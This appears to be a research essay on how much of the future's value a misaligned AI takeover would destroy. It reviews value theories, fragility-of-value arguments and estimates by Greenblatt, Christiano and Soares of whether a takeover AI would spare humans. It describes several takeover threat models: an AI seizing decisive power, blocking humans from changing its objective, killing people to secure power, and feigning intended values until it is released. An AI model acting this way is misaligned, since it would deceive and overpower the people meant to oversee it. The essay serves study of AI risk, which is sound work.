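On a linear view, the size of the loss also depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than the uses civilisation would otherwise choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses are probably far better than the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a precise version of this claim as a possible argument for Dichotomy, the view that nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless.

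The precise claim concerns how much value each likely future use of resources would produce per unit. It compares the average for two groups:

- uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one;
- uses that do some good but are less than 90% as efficient as a use at the 99.9th percentile.

The claim is true if the lower group's average is less than a thousandth of the top group's. If so, people who settled every reachable star system but used them in ordinary ways would achieve less than 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. A takeover that confined them to the solar system would destroy almost all the value they would otherwise have achieved, but this loss would be less than 0.1% of the best feasible future's value.

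Whether the claim is true depends on how future civilisations are likely to use resources, so it is a bad argument to say that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. As the paper points out, almost none of those arrangements are working cars either, but General Motors still makes cars. The physical limits on computation probably also limit how much value a given amount of resources can produce, although that limit could be very high.

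Some of the evidence in favour comes from reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky described a few seconds of bliss during his epilepsy as worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both exaggerated. In a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, more than half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second, and many gave much higher ratios. If the intensity of experiences followed a bell curve, the top two in a lifetime would usually be close together. But people may be poor at judging such ratios from memory, intensity is not the same as value, and a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

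Research on perception, however, gives some reason to think that extra resources might produce less and less additional pleasure. Under Weber-Fechner laws, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of a light's intensity adds about the same amount of perceived brightness. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern. But *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the pattern could hold within each kind of experience while the differences between kinds remain enormous. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet holding a baby may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

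People's preferences also count against the claim. The paper compares ten years as good as the best experiences of a person's life with three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad on balance. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so if the best possible experience were much more than a thousand times better than the best human ones, the second option should be better. Most people would probably choose the first, or at least be unsure. In the paper's informal polls, people also generally said they would refuse a 50% risk of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though this may partly reflect a separate wish not to die.

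These choices are weaker evidence than they may seem. They compare the best possible experience with the peaks of a human life, whereas the claim compares the best uses of resources with the average of other likely uses, which might be much worse than those peaks. We may also be unable to imagine what the best experiences would be like. Humans evolved to reproduce rather than to be happy, and evolution favored intense pain more than intense pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of minds might be capable of joy as strong as the worst human pain.

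*Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that we should be agnostic about the claim even if pleasure is all that matters. The claim is even harder to assess under other theories of wellbeing. For example, if appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is unclear how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

### Futures worse than extinction

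A future with astronomical amounts of suffering could be worse than no future at all. Researchers call the risk of such a future an "s-risk". The value of such a future depends partly on how heavily suffering counts against happiness. Suppose that people use 90% of cosmic resources as well as possible, and AI fills the other 10% with suffering as intense as the people's happiness. On a linear view that gives both equal weight, the future is worth 80% of the best feasible one. If suffering counts four times as much, it is worth 50%, and if it counts ten times as much, it is worth −10%, a loss of 110%. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates the weight at roughly four to ten, after allowing for uncertainty about ethics.

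A product of factors between 0 and 1 can't represent futures of negative value, because it is never less than zero. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two of them would multiply to a positive number and make a future that is terrible in two ways look good. A better model would add up the bad things separately and subtract them from the good. MacAskill acknowledges that the essays mostly focus on improving good futures rather than preventing ones of negative value, though he regards s-risks as serious.

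Leaving out losses above 100% distorts the expected loss most when the worst futures are extremely bad. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, with a 99% chance of a future worth 60 and a 1% chance of one worth −5,000. Treating the terrible future as no worse than extinction gives an expected value of 59.4, a loss of about 41%. Counting its full value lowers the expected value to 9.4, a loss of about 91%. If the terrible future is twice as bad, the expected value falls to −40.6, a loss of about 141%. The expected loss then depends mostly on how bad one unlikely outcome would be, which is very hard to estimate.

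Ordinary bounded views could avoid this by setting a floor on badness as well as a ceiling on goodness, but a floor is difficult to defend. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical future in which the whole solar system supports huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. A technology might bring civilisation to a painless end before this begins, but it might instead create ten times as many suffering beings. If that outcome is ten times as bad, using the technology is better only if the chance of that outcome is below 10%. This threshold seems at least fairly plausible. But if the original future were already near a floor on badness, ten times as many suffering beings would be hardly any worse, and even a small chance of a painless end would justify the risk.

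A theory that limits how good the future can be, but not how bad, can greatly change the ranking of AI outcomes. Suppose humanity keeps the solar system and AI fills 1,000 other star systems with suffering. On a linear view with equal weights, this is very slightly worse than losing everything, because 1,000 star systems are a negligible part of 10²². On a bounded view with N₀ at 1 and no limit on badness, the solar system contributes 0.63, and the suffering subtracts 1,000 if it counts as much per star system as the first small amounts of good do. The loss is then about 100,000% of the future's value.

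The same theory could make human survival undesirable. If one star system is enough to bring the future's value close to the ceiling, but all 10²² star systems could be full of suffering, the worst future is over 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny probability of the worst future would then make the expected value of survival negative. This might not follow if aliens would settle the same space after human extinction and were more likely than humans to create suffering.

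A similar choice arises for the saturation view. The Cosmos Institute points out that if the badness of suffering levels off as the value of happiness does, a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion. If it does not, tiny probabilities of immense suffering can dominate every decision. MacAskill considers it an open question how best to account for suffering.

### Averaging across theories

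Averaging across theories, with each weighted by its probability, is one way to handle uncertainty about which is correct, but it requires a common unit, which theories of value don't have. Multiplying all the values in a theory by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks futures or gambles, yet it gives the theory much more influence on the average.

A person might think the linear view and the bounded view with N₀ = 1 are equally likely. They could match the two scales by setting extinction at zero on both and assuming either that the best feasible future is equally valuable on both, or that a flourishing solar system is.

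| What has equal value on both theories | Average value of the solar system | Average value of the best feasible future | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best feasible future | 0.32 | 1 | 68% |
| A flourishing solar system | 1 | 5 × 10²¹ | over 99.99% |

The person's beliefs about AI and their confidence in each theory are the same in both rows, but the loss is partial in one and near-total in the other.

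Moorhouse and MacAskill object to matching theories by giving the best feasible future the same value on each one. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe is vastly larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the linear view's weight in decisions about outcomes of a given size to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that a theory on which size matters so much should lose influence because the universe turns out to be bigger.

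They find two other methods more plausible. One is to give every theory the same variance, so that value is equally spread out across possible futures under each theory. The other is to compare theories in pairs and look for judgements they share, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is. Both methods make the gap between extinction and the best feasible future larger on a linear view than on a bounded one, which favours near-total estimates of the loss in the solar-system case.

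The choice of method for comparing theories can also change which risks look worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally among a linear view, a view with a ceiling and a floor, and a view with only a ceiling. Matching the theories at the best feasible future strongly favours the cautious option and makes the ambitious one far worse than extinction. Giving the theories equal variances puts the cautious option only slightly ahead. The pairwise comparison makes the ambitious option much better than the cautious one.

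*Beyond Existential Risk* is more sceptical of all these methods. Philosophers have not agreed on one, and some doubt that such comparisons mean anything. The paper also warns that some methods can give extreme theories too much influence. Suppose that an ordinary use of resources has the same value on every theory. A person is 90% confident that the best uses are ten times better, 9% confident that they are 1,000 times better, and 0.9% confident that they are 100,000 times better. These possibilities contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the expected value of the best uses, so the least likely one has the most influence. A 0.09% chance that the best uses are ten billion times better would contribute 9 million.

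If one keeps adding more extreme possibilities in this way, the expected value of the best uses grows without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill had argued that merely being uncertain whether a few uses are far better than the rest is enough to make those uses far better in expectation. The later paper treats the unlimited growth as a reason to distrust that kind of reasoning.

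## Why misaligned AI might leave almost nothing of value

Even someone who has settled on a theory of value needs to know what a misaligned AI would do with the resources it seized. The argument that it would leave almost nothing of value has five steps:

1. An AI system gains decisive power over the world.
2. Its aims differ from good ones.
3. It optimises hard, searching very widely for whatever outcome satisfies its aims best.
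4. It controls nearly all the resources within reach.
5. Nobody corrects it later.

A takeover happens only if an AI gains decisive power. How much value the takeover destroys depends mostly on how hard the AI optimises, whether it controls nearly all resources, and whether anyone later corrects the outcome. If people regained control after a century, for example, and most of space was still untouched, the lasting loss could be tiny, because so short a delay loses very little value by Bostrom's calculation. The AI's aims affect both the likelihood of a takeover and the damage it does. An AI with good aims would have less reason to seize power against people's wishes, and some mistaken aims would do far more harm than others.

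A takeover could be likely even if the AI's aims were not very bad. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two might still fight over the energy needed to make them.

Hard optimisation is a separate assumption too. Grace describes AI systems that push towards a goal without consistently maximising anything. One that worked to make Walmart profitable would plan and forecast, but it wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed it to behave that way. Businesses might prefer such systems, since a relentless maximiser with slightly wrong aims could harm its owner. An AI with only short-term aims, such as winning a timed chess game, would also have little reason to gather resources across space.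 But systems like these may be less likely to take over, so hard optimisers could carry out most takeovers even if they were rare.

### The fragility of value

The best-known argument that an AI with the wrong aims would leave almost nothing of value comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he argued that human value has many parts and that a future lacking just one of them could be almost worthless.

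Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. An AI might learn almost everything people care about except their dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It could then find a single excellent experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach. In another example, people feel that they have made discoveries or helped friends, but none of it is real. In a third, a civilisation makes real discoveries but has nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission would, on its own, leave almost nothing of value, but he doesn't claim that this is true of every value.

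*In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. It adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these qualities. If so, the future could presumably still be valuable without many other human traits. Losing most of the future's value is also a weaker claim than losing almost all of it.

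Yudkowsky argues that a mind can explore without valuing novelty for its own sake. It can search until further searching is no longer worth the effort, and then use the best option it has found again and again. So even though exploring is useful, a successful mind need not develop boredom.

In the comment thread *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the economist Robin Hanson disagreed with the essay's conclusion and asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who calls the result fortunate is judging it by the values that evolution happened to produce. Another commenter agreed that relentless optimisation of an imprecise aim would probably make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if one system gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. Competition might favour minds that keep learning, but it would not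 guarantee that they were conscious or cared about one another.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, they reject the hope that AI systems would value curiosity, beauty or fairness because these are useful. In *Losing the Future*, they apply similar reasoning to consciousness, guessing that efficient thought does not require it, much as the computer Deep Blue could play chess without feeling pleasure or pain. If so, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no reason to create or preserve conscious minds unless it valued them for their own sake. They put the chance that it would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and about happy experiences lower still, but they stress that these are guesses.

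Those figures leave some room for a future full of happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares would still consider it a tragedy if an AI filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, because people could have had much richer lives. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, might consider the same outcome nearly ideal. If a hedonist gave this outcome a 10% chance after a takeover and expected nothing of value otherwise, they would expect to lose about 90% of the future's value rather than nearly all of it.

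In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their standard is not narrowly human and that they would welcome strange civilisations with values unlike their own. They argue that most possible minds would not share this tolerance, so an AI with decisive power would probably prevent such civilisations from arising. Soares tells a parable in which an AI fills galaxies with puppet shows whose lines are never the same twice, but nobody is conscious to watch them. An AI that valued complexity could therefore still create a worthless future.

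The book's critics have often focused on other steps in its argument. A reviewer for Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and raises three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. All three bear mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on all of them and still disagree about how much of the future's value a takeover would destroy.

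### A formal result about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model mathematically what happens when an objective is missing part of what a person values. The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so anyone who keeps raising one attribute must eventually lower another. The robot changes the world until it has maximized its objective, and nobody revises the objective along the way.

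Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final. They point out that this outcome is unsurprising and need not be bad.

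Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it becomes arbitrarily bad, meaning that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. The first is that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

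An invented example shows what the conditions do. Let a and b be two attributes with a + b ≤ 10, and let utility be:

U = 2 − e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ

Utility is zero when both attributes are zero, and the best feasible state has 5 of each. The robot maximises only attribute a, so it pushes attribute b to its minimum.

| Minimum of b | Final value of a | Loss compared with the best feasible state |
|---|---|---|
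| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| −1 | 11 | 136% |
| −5 | 15 | about 7,500% |

The person's preferences and the robot's objective are the same in every row. The loss grows because b can fall lower, as it could if b measured people's wellbeing and negative values meant suffering. If utility were a + b, the compactness condition would fail, and moving everything into a would not reduce utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. As the system optimises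 this objective, utility first rises, then levels off and falls below its starting point.

The loss in this example is still partial. If the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, each ends up at about 7.1 and the other two attributes at zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start. The best feasible state, with 5 of each attribute, gives 20, so the loss is about 29% of the achievable utility.

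The theorem also depends on the objective staying fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, it can do better on its objective without harming the person. The person can also update the objective regularly to cover whatever matters most at the time, which works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Combining the two methods leads to the best feasible state. But the person must still be able to change the objective, and an AI that had taken over would probably prevent that.

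*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this work with other research on limiting how hard AI systems optimise. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, stopping the robot early reliably protects the person only if there is a limit on how fast the robot can do damage. In the worst case, the robot sacrifices a huge amount of an attribute its objective leaves out for a tiny gain in that objective, and the person does best to switch it off immediately.

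### How the parts of value combine

An even simpler example shows the difference between misalignment and the size of the loss. Ten units of resources can be divided between two goods, a and b. An AI cares only about a, so it spends all ten on a.

If value is a × b, the best division is five units each, with a value of 25. The AI's division is worth nothing, a loss of 100%. If value is √a + √b, the best division is again five units each, with a value of about 4.47. The AI's division is worth √10, or about 3.16, a loss of about 29%. The AI has the same aims and resources in both cases, so the losses differ only because of how value depends on a and b.

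The first case works like the product of factors in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model. In both cases, though, the AI's aims overlap with what is valuable. If the AI used all ten units for paperclips, the loss would be 100% in both cases.

Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a part of value entirely. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators trained on faces almost never leave out the nose. She thinks someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from large amounts of data seems more likely to get many things slightly wrong.

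The two-goods example can represent smaller errors by letting the AI care somewhat too much about a and too little about b.

| Units of a | Units of b | Loss if value is a × b | Loss if value is √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 64% | 11% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 96% | 23% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 29% |

Moving a single unit reduces value by only 4% even when value is a product, which supports Grace. But small errors compound if value has many parts. If the future's value were the product of 100 such pairs of goods and the AI moved one unit in each, the future would retain 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%, of its value, even though no part would be missing.

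If value is a sum of square roots rather than a product, the loss depends on the share of goods the AI ignores. With 100 goods, an AI that ignores one and divides resources equally among the rest loses only 0.5% of the value. An AI that cares about just one of the 100 loses 90%, and one that cares about just one of 10,000 loses 99%. Near-total loss is therefore possible without multiplication, but only if the AI ignores nearly all of the goods.

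Yudkowsky has claimed that value is also fragile to small errors. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness. He argues that as random changes were made to the description, the value created by an AI that followed it would fall quickly. But errors in training need not resemble random changes to a file, so learned values may not go wrong in this way.

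### Whether other people's values would be just as bad

Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law. Two measures of value may agree in ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones. Hard optimisation pushes towards extremes, so it tends to produce outcomes that score very highly on the slightly wrong measure but are no better, by the correct measure, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight and thinks it needs a much fuller account of when the two measures disagree.

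If the argument works, it applies to people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with living in a machine that simulates a life. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures have lost almost all value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on many everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with cosmic resources, classical utilitarians might fill space with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure could favour slightly different kinds and regard each other's futures as worthless.

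Taken to its limit, the argument implies that a person could not trust anyone else with the future, or even a later version of themselves who had read a different book. Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" for a fundamental mistrust towards Nature, and the "even deeper" kind extends this mistrust to other people. He thinks the usual assumptions about AI risk push towards this even deeper kind, though he does not hold the view himself or attribute it to Yudkowsky. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, treat differences between people's values as a separate argument for AI risk.

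The extension also affects the comparison between an AI takeover and what would otherwise have happened. If slightly different values ruin almost everything, someone might value the best feasible future at 100, a future run by other people at 3 and a future run by misaligned AI at 2. For this person, a takeover is a loss of 98% compared with the best feasible future but only 33% compared with the human-run one, so preventing it would save just one point out of 100.

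A common reply is that people would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough. Unlike AI systems, humans do have similar bodies and genes and share much of their psychology. But Carlsmith calls convergence a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Soares expects AI minds to have a tangle of conflicting drives, and their final values to depend on how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith points out that this description also fits human minds fairly well.

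Even if people's values don't converge, the conclusion might not follow, because people might still think well of one another's futures, for instance if each cared a little about what the others wanted. Carlsmith himself expects many people would create far better futures than a paperclip-maximising AI would. If he is right, some differences in values are tolerable even under strong optimisation, and some AI systems might have values within the tolerable range.

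Grace similarly describes human values as a region rather than a single point. One person could arrive at different places within it, depending on how their reflection went. An AI with values inside that region would do no worse, on average, than other people would. The loss would be near-total only if the AI's values were far enough outside the region, and nobody knows how far that is.

Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from giving any agent complete control. Societies have never relied on everyone having identical values, and checks and balances exist partly so that nobody has to depend on how someone else would use absolute power. But he warns that dividing power among many AI systems would not be enough if none of them cared about anything good. For example, a universe shared by AIs that only wanted to make staples and AIs that only wanted to make thumb tacks might be little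 better than one full of paperclips.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that population growth also adds people with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet is probably not bad for those already alive. The reader concludes that adding AI systems need not be bad either, unless they are warlike or form a coalition against humans. The comparison is weaker for an AI that has already taken over, because people can usually trade with newcomers but may have nothing to offer a vastly more powerful system.

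### Possible goals and likely goals

Almost all possible goals would probably lead to a worthless future if an AI pursued them with all the resources within reach, but this does not mean that almost all likely goals would. The General Motors comparison in *Beyond Existential Risk* applies to goals as well as to uses of resources. AI developers do not choose goals at random, just as the company does not arrange matter at random when it makes cars. Even if only one in 10³⁰ possible goals were good, training could still have a 50% chance of giving an AI a good one.

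In the 2009 comment thread, the case for pessimism appears as "big space, small target, poor aim". Yudkowsky's argument depends on the poor aim as well as the number of possible goals, because someone who aims well can hit a small target in a big space.

He has given a reason to expect that developers will fail to give AI the values they intend. Training can correct an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but an AI with the wrong values may still behave well in every case the developers test, and nothing in the world will show that it would behave badly elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares also know of no reason why gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, would be likely to produce minds that care about others.

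Grace thinks the AI's aim could be quite good. More training data should bring an AI's values closer to human ones, and she can't think of any slight difference that would be disastrous. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values so that people will release it, because its real values could be almost anything.

The comparison with faces is also imperfect, because a face generator needs to produce typical faces, whereas a hard optimiser would look for whatever scored highest on the values it had learned. The highest-scoring outcome could be unlike anything in its training data, so a system that is accurate on ordinary cases might still choose something terrible.

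Cars are also easier to test safely than AI systems. General Motors can drive its cars before selling them and repair those with faults. Developers can study how an AI behaves under supervision, but they can't safely test what it would do with decisive power.

Knowing which goals training usually produces would not be enough to estimate the loss from a takeover, because some goals make a takeover more likely. In a hypothetical population of 100 AI systems, 90 have nearly human values and 10 have alien ones. If each system in the first group has a 5% chance of taking over when given the opportunity, and each in the second has a 60% chance, the expected number of takeovers is 4.5 from the first group and 6 from the second. The alien systems make up 10% of the population but account for about 57% of the expected takeovers. Evidence about the values of current AI models may therefore lead us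 to underestimate the damage from a takeover, unless it also covers which systems would seize power.

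## What of value could remain after an AI takeover

Some humans might survive an AI takeover, and the AI systems might have good lives of their own or share some human values because they learned from human writing. Other civilisations might also use part of space well. People who expect a near-total loss instead imagine an AI that takes everything and makes nothing good with it.

On a linear view, a takeover avoids a near-total loss only if more than 2% of the best feasible future's value remains, which is as much as people could achieve by using 2 × 10²⁰ star systems as well as possible. On the bounded view with N₀ = 1, four well-used star systems would provide 98% of the maximum value.

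### Whether people would survive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many of the people alive at the time of a takeover would die. He counts an event as a takeover only if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all the power held by Earth-originating civilisations. It would not count if the systems bought that power from people and largely kept their side of the deal. "Death" includes changing people so much against their will that they become someone else, but not copying their minds onto computers if they would accept this on reflection. "Extinction" means that the takeover kills every human within 300 years.

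Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and, on average, kill about half of all people. He calls the topic very speculative and gives rough figures for three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry destroys the conditions people need to live | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
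| AI systems want to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| Killing people helps AI systems gain or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average, under the same condition |

Industry could kill everyone without any AI intending it, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for materials. An AI would give up little to prevent this. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. In a separate comment, Greenblatt estimates that a year's delay would lose one part in 10 billion of the reachable cosmic resources. At that rate, a month's delay would lose about a sixth of one galaxy, out of 20 billion. Keeping people only as computer copies might take a trillionth of the resources or less.

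He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AI systems would be at least slightly motivated to make such a sacrifice, and a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month mattered a great deal to it. Several AI systems might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause. Or an AI might never get round to it, just as people and organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives him roughly a 70% chance that a slight motivation exists and is enough.

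An AI could keep humans alive because of its own values or as part of a trade. Aliens it met might offer it something in return. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, a distant civilisation that had kept control of its own AI might simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that spare people. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people too.

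A slight motivation to spare people would do little to stop an AI from killing them to take over. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers this the most plausible route to extinction, because an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, and a lethal virus would remove most of those threats at once. Greenblatt replies that coup leaders often try to avoid bloodshed. Mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could build its power gradually. Other readers point out that the comparison with coups is imperfect because a dictator, unlike an AI, needs people to rule.

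If value scales linearly with resources, almost all of the future's potential value would be lost even if people flourished throughout the solar system. Greenblatt calls an AI's motivation to keep people alive "large" if the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on doing so. But if it gave people exactly a thousandth, they used it as well as possible, and the AI made nothing good with the rest, 99.9% of the value would still be lost.

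On the bounded view with N₀ at 1, a flourishing solar system retains 63% of the value, so a 75% chance of avoiding extinction would retain up to 47% on average. The true figure would be lower, because people might survive without flourishing. An AI only slightly motivated to preserve humanity might wreck the biosphere and keep people in a shelter.

### Whether a tiny amount of kindness would be enough

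Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would kill them. It could burn Earth's plants and animals for energy. Even if it didn't, it might enclose the sun to collect solar power, which would freeze Earth. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence and might build another. Horses outlived their economic usefulness because some people like them, but Soares thinks making an AI care about humans even a little is almost as hard as giving it good aims in general.

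In reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the assumption that an AI would be totally indifferent to human survival. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought most societies would pay far more than that to help aliens or respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%. For example, rival AI systems might fight, and the one that cared least about people's safety might expand a few days faster and win.

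In a later exchange, Christiano pointed out that humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Human kindness evolved without being designed, so AI systems might also turn out slightly kind even if developers do not know how to make them so. Developers also train AI to imitate people and to appear kind. Christiano thought these considerations were consistent with a probability of about 50%, or somewhat lower, but not with one close to zero.

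Soares doubted that people are kind in the relevant way. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise choose to transform people rather than give them what they want. Or it might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up.

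Christiano answered that when people try to help a creature and it clearly hates the help, they usually try something else. An AI could notice that humans object to being killed without having a perfect theory of what they would want after long reflection. In response, Soares took more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and reshape them, though he remained sceptical that it would do right by them.

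Their disagreement matters enormously to anyone alive at the time, but Soares says that control of cosmic resources matters far more than whether humanity ends up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or extinct. On a bounded view, humanity's survival could account for most of the future's value, as long as the survivors had enough space and freedom to live well.

Readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a different objection, that an AI with a slight fondness for Earth might still not preserve it. One compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. A galaxy may be a tiny share of what an AI could reach, but it contains about a hundred billion stars, and the AI might prefer what it could do with those stars to a living Earth.

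Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a small share of its resources, regardless of how much it could do with that share. He thought most people had motives like this, and that even a fairly committed utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader found this plausible for humans but not for a typical system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful behaviour. If the reader is right, an AI that values its own goals linearly is among the least likely to spare people.

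Another reader pointed out that humans might be one of a vast number of things the AI cared about slightly. An AI with a billion such concerns, each worth a billionth of its resources, would have nothing left for its main goals, so it would have to neglect some of the minor concerns. After this discussion, Greenblatt became a little more pessimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to perhaps 35%. He gave about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough in their own right to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive.

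### The lives of the AI systems

The AI systems themselves might be conscious and enjoy their lives. Since they would control far more resources than any surviving humans, their wellbeing could preserve much more value than the survivors' could, on a linear view.

In 2018, Christiano asked which misaligned AI systems would make good successors to humanity. He did not think people should welcome whatever their AI "descendants" chose to do. That attitude treats AI systems like children, and he thought comparing them to corporations was just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo, for example, could spread through space in pursuit of something like profit.

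Christiano thought that some misaligned successors might be good. In his deliberately implausible example, people simulate Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, and then give that civilisation control of the real world. Nobody has given its members human aims, but it might still deserve the future as much as humanity does. The idea appealed to him partly because of the golden rule, since people in the simulated civilisation's position would hope for the same treatment. A critic doubted that anyone could predict how such aliens would behave once they had power, but Christiano thought that rerunning the simulation under many conditions would reveal a great deal.

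The researcher Matthew Barnett went further in 2024, arguing that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to expect a future run by misaligned AI to be worse than one run by humans. Such a utilitarian cares whether beings are happy or get what they want, not whether they want the same things as people. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers could take satisfaction in making paperclips, as a person might in buying a luxury watch.

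Barnett also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it might also arise in sophisticated AI systems. Most scientific theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and AI systems could do this in the same ways.

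Barnett adds that human control would not put utilitarians in charge. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with computers full of happy minds. He expects people to spend most of their resources on their own comfort, so whether the AI systems that work for them are conscious will depend mainly on which designs are cheapest, as it would after a takeover. He concludes that aligning AI with human preferences has unclear value for a total utilitarian, plausibly close to zero, but is clearly valuable for anyone who cares about people now alive or about the survival of the human species.

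Greenblatt replied that Barnett was wrong about where most of the value would come from. He thinks the vast majority will come from people or AI systems that deliberately try to create as much value as possible, because only a tiny share of available computing power will go to economic production. Only part of that production would involve minds that matter morally, and those minds would be far less valuable than minds designed to have the best possible lives.

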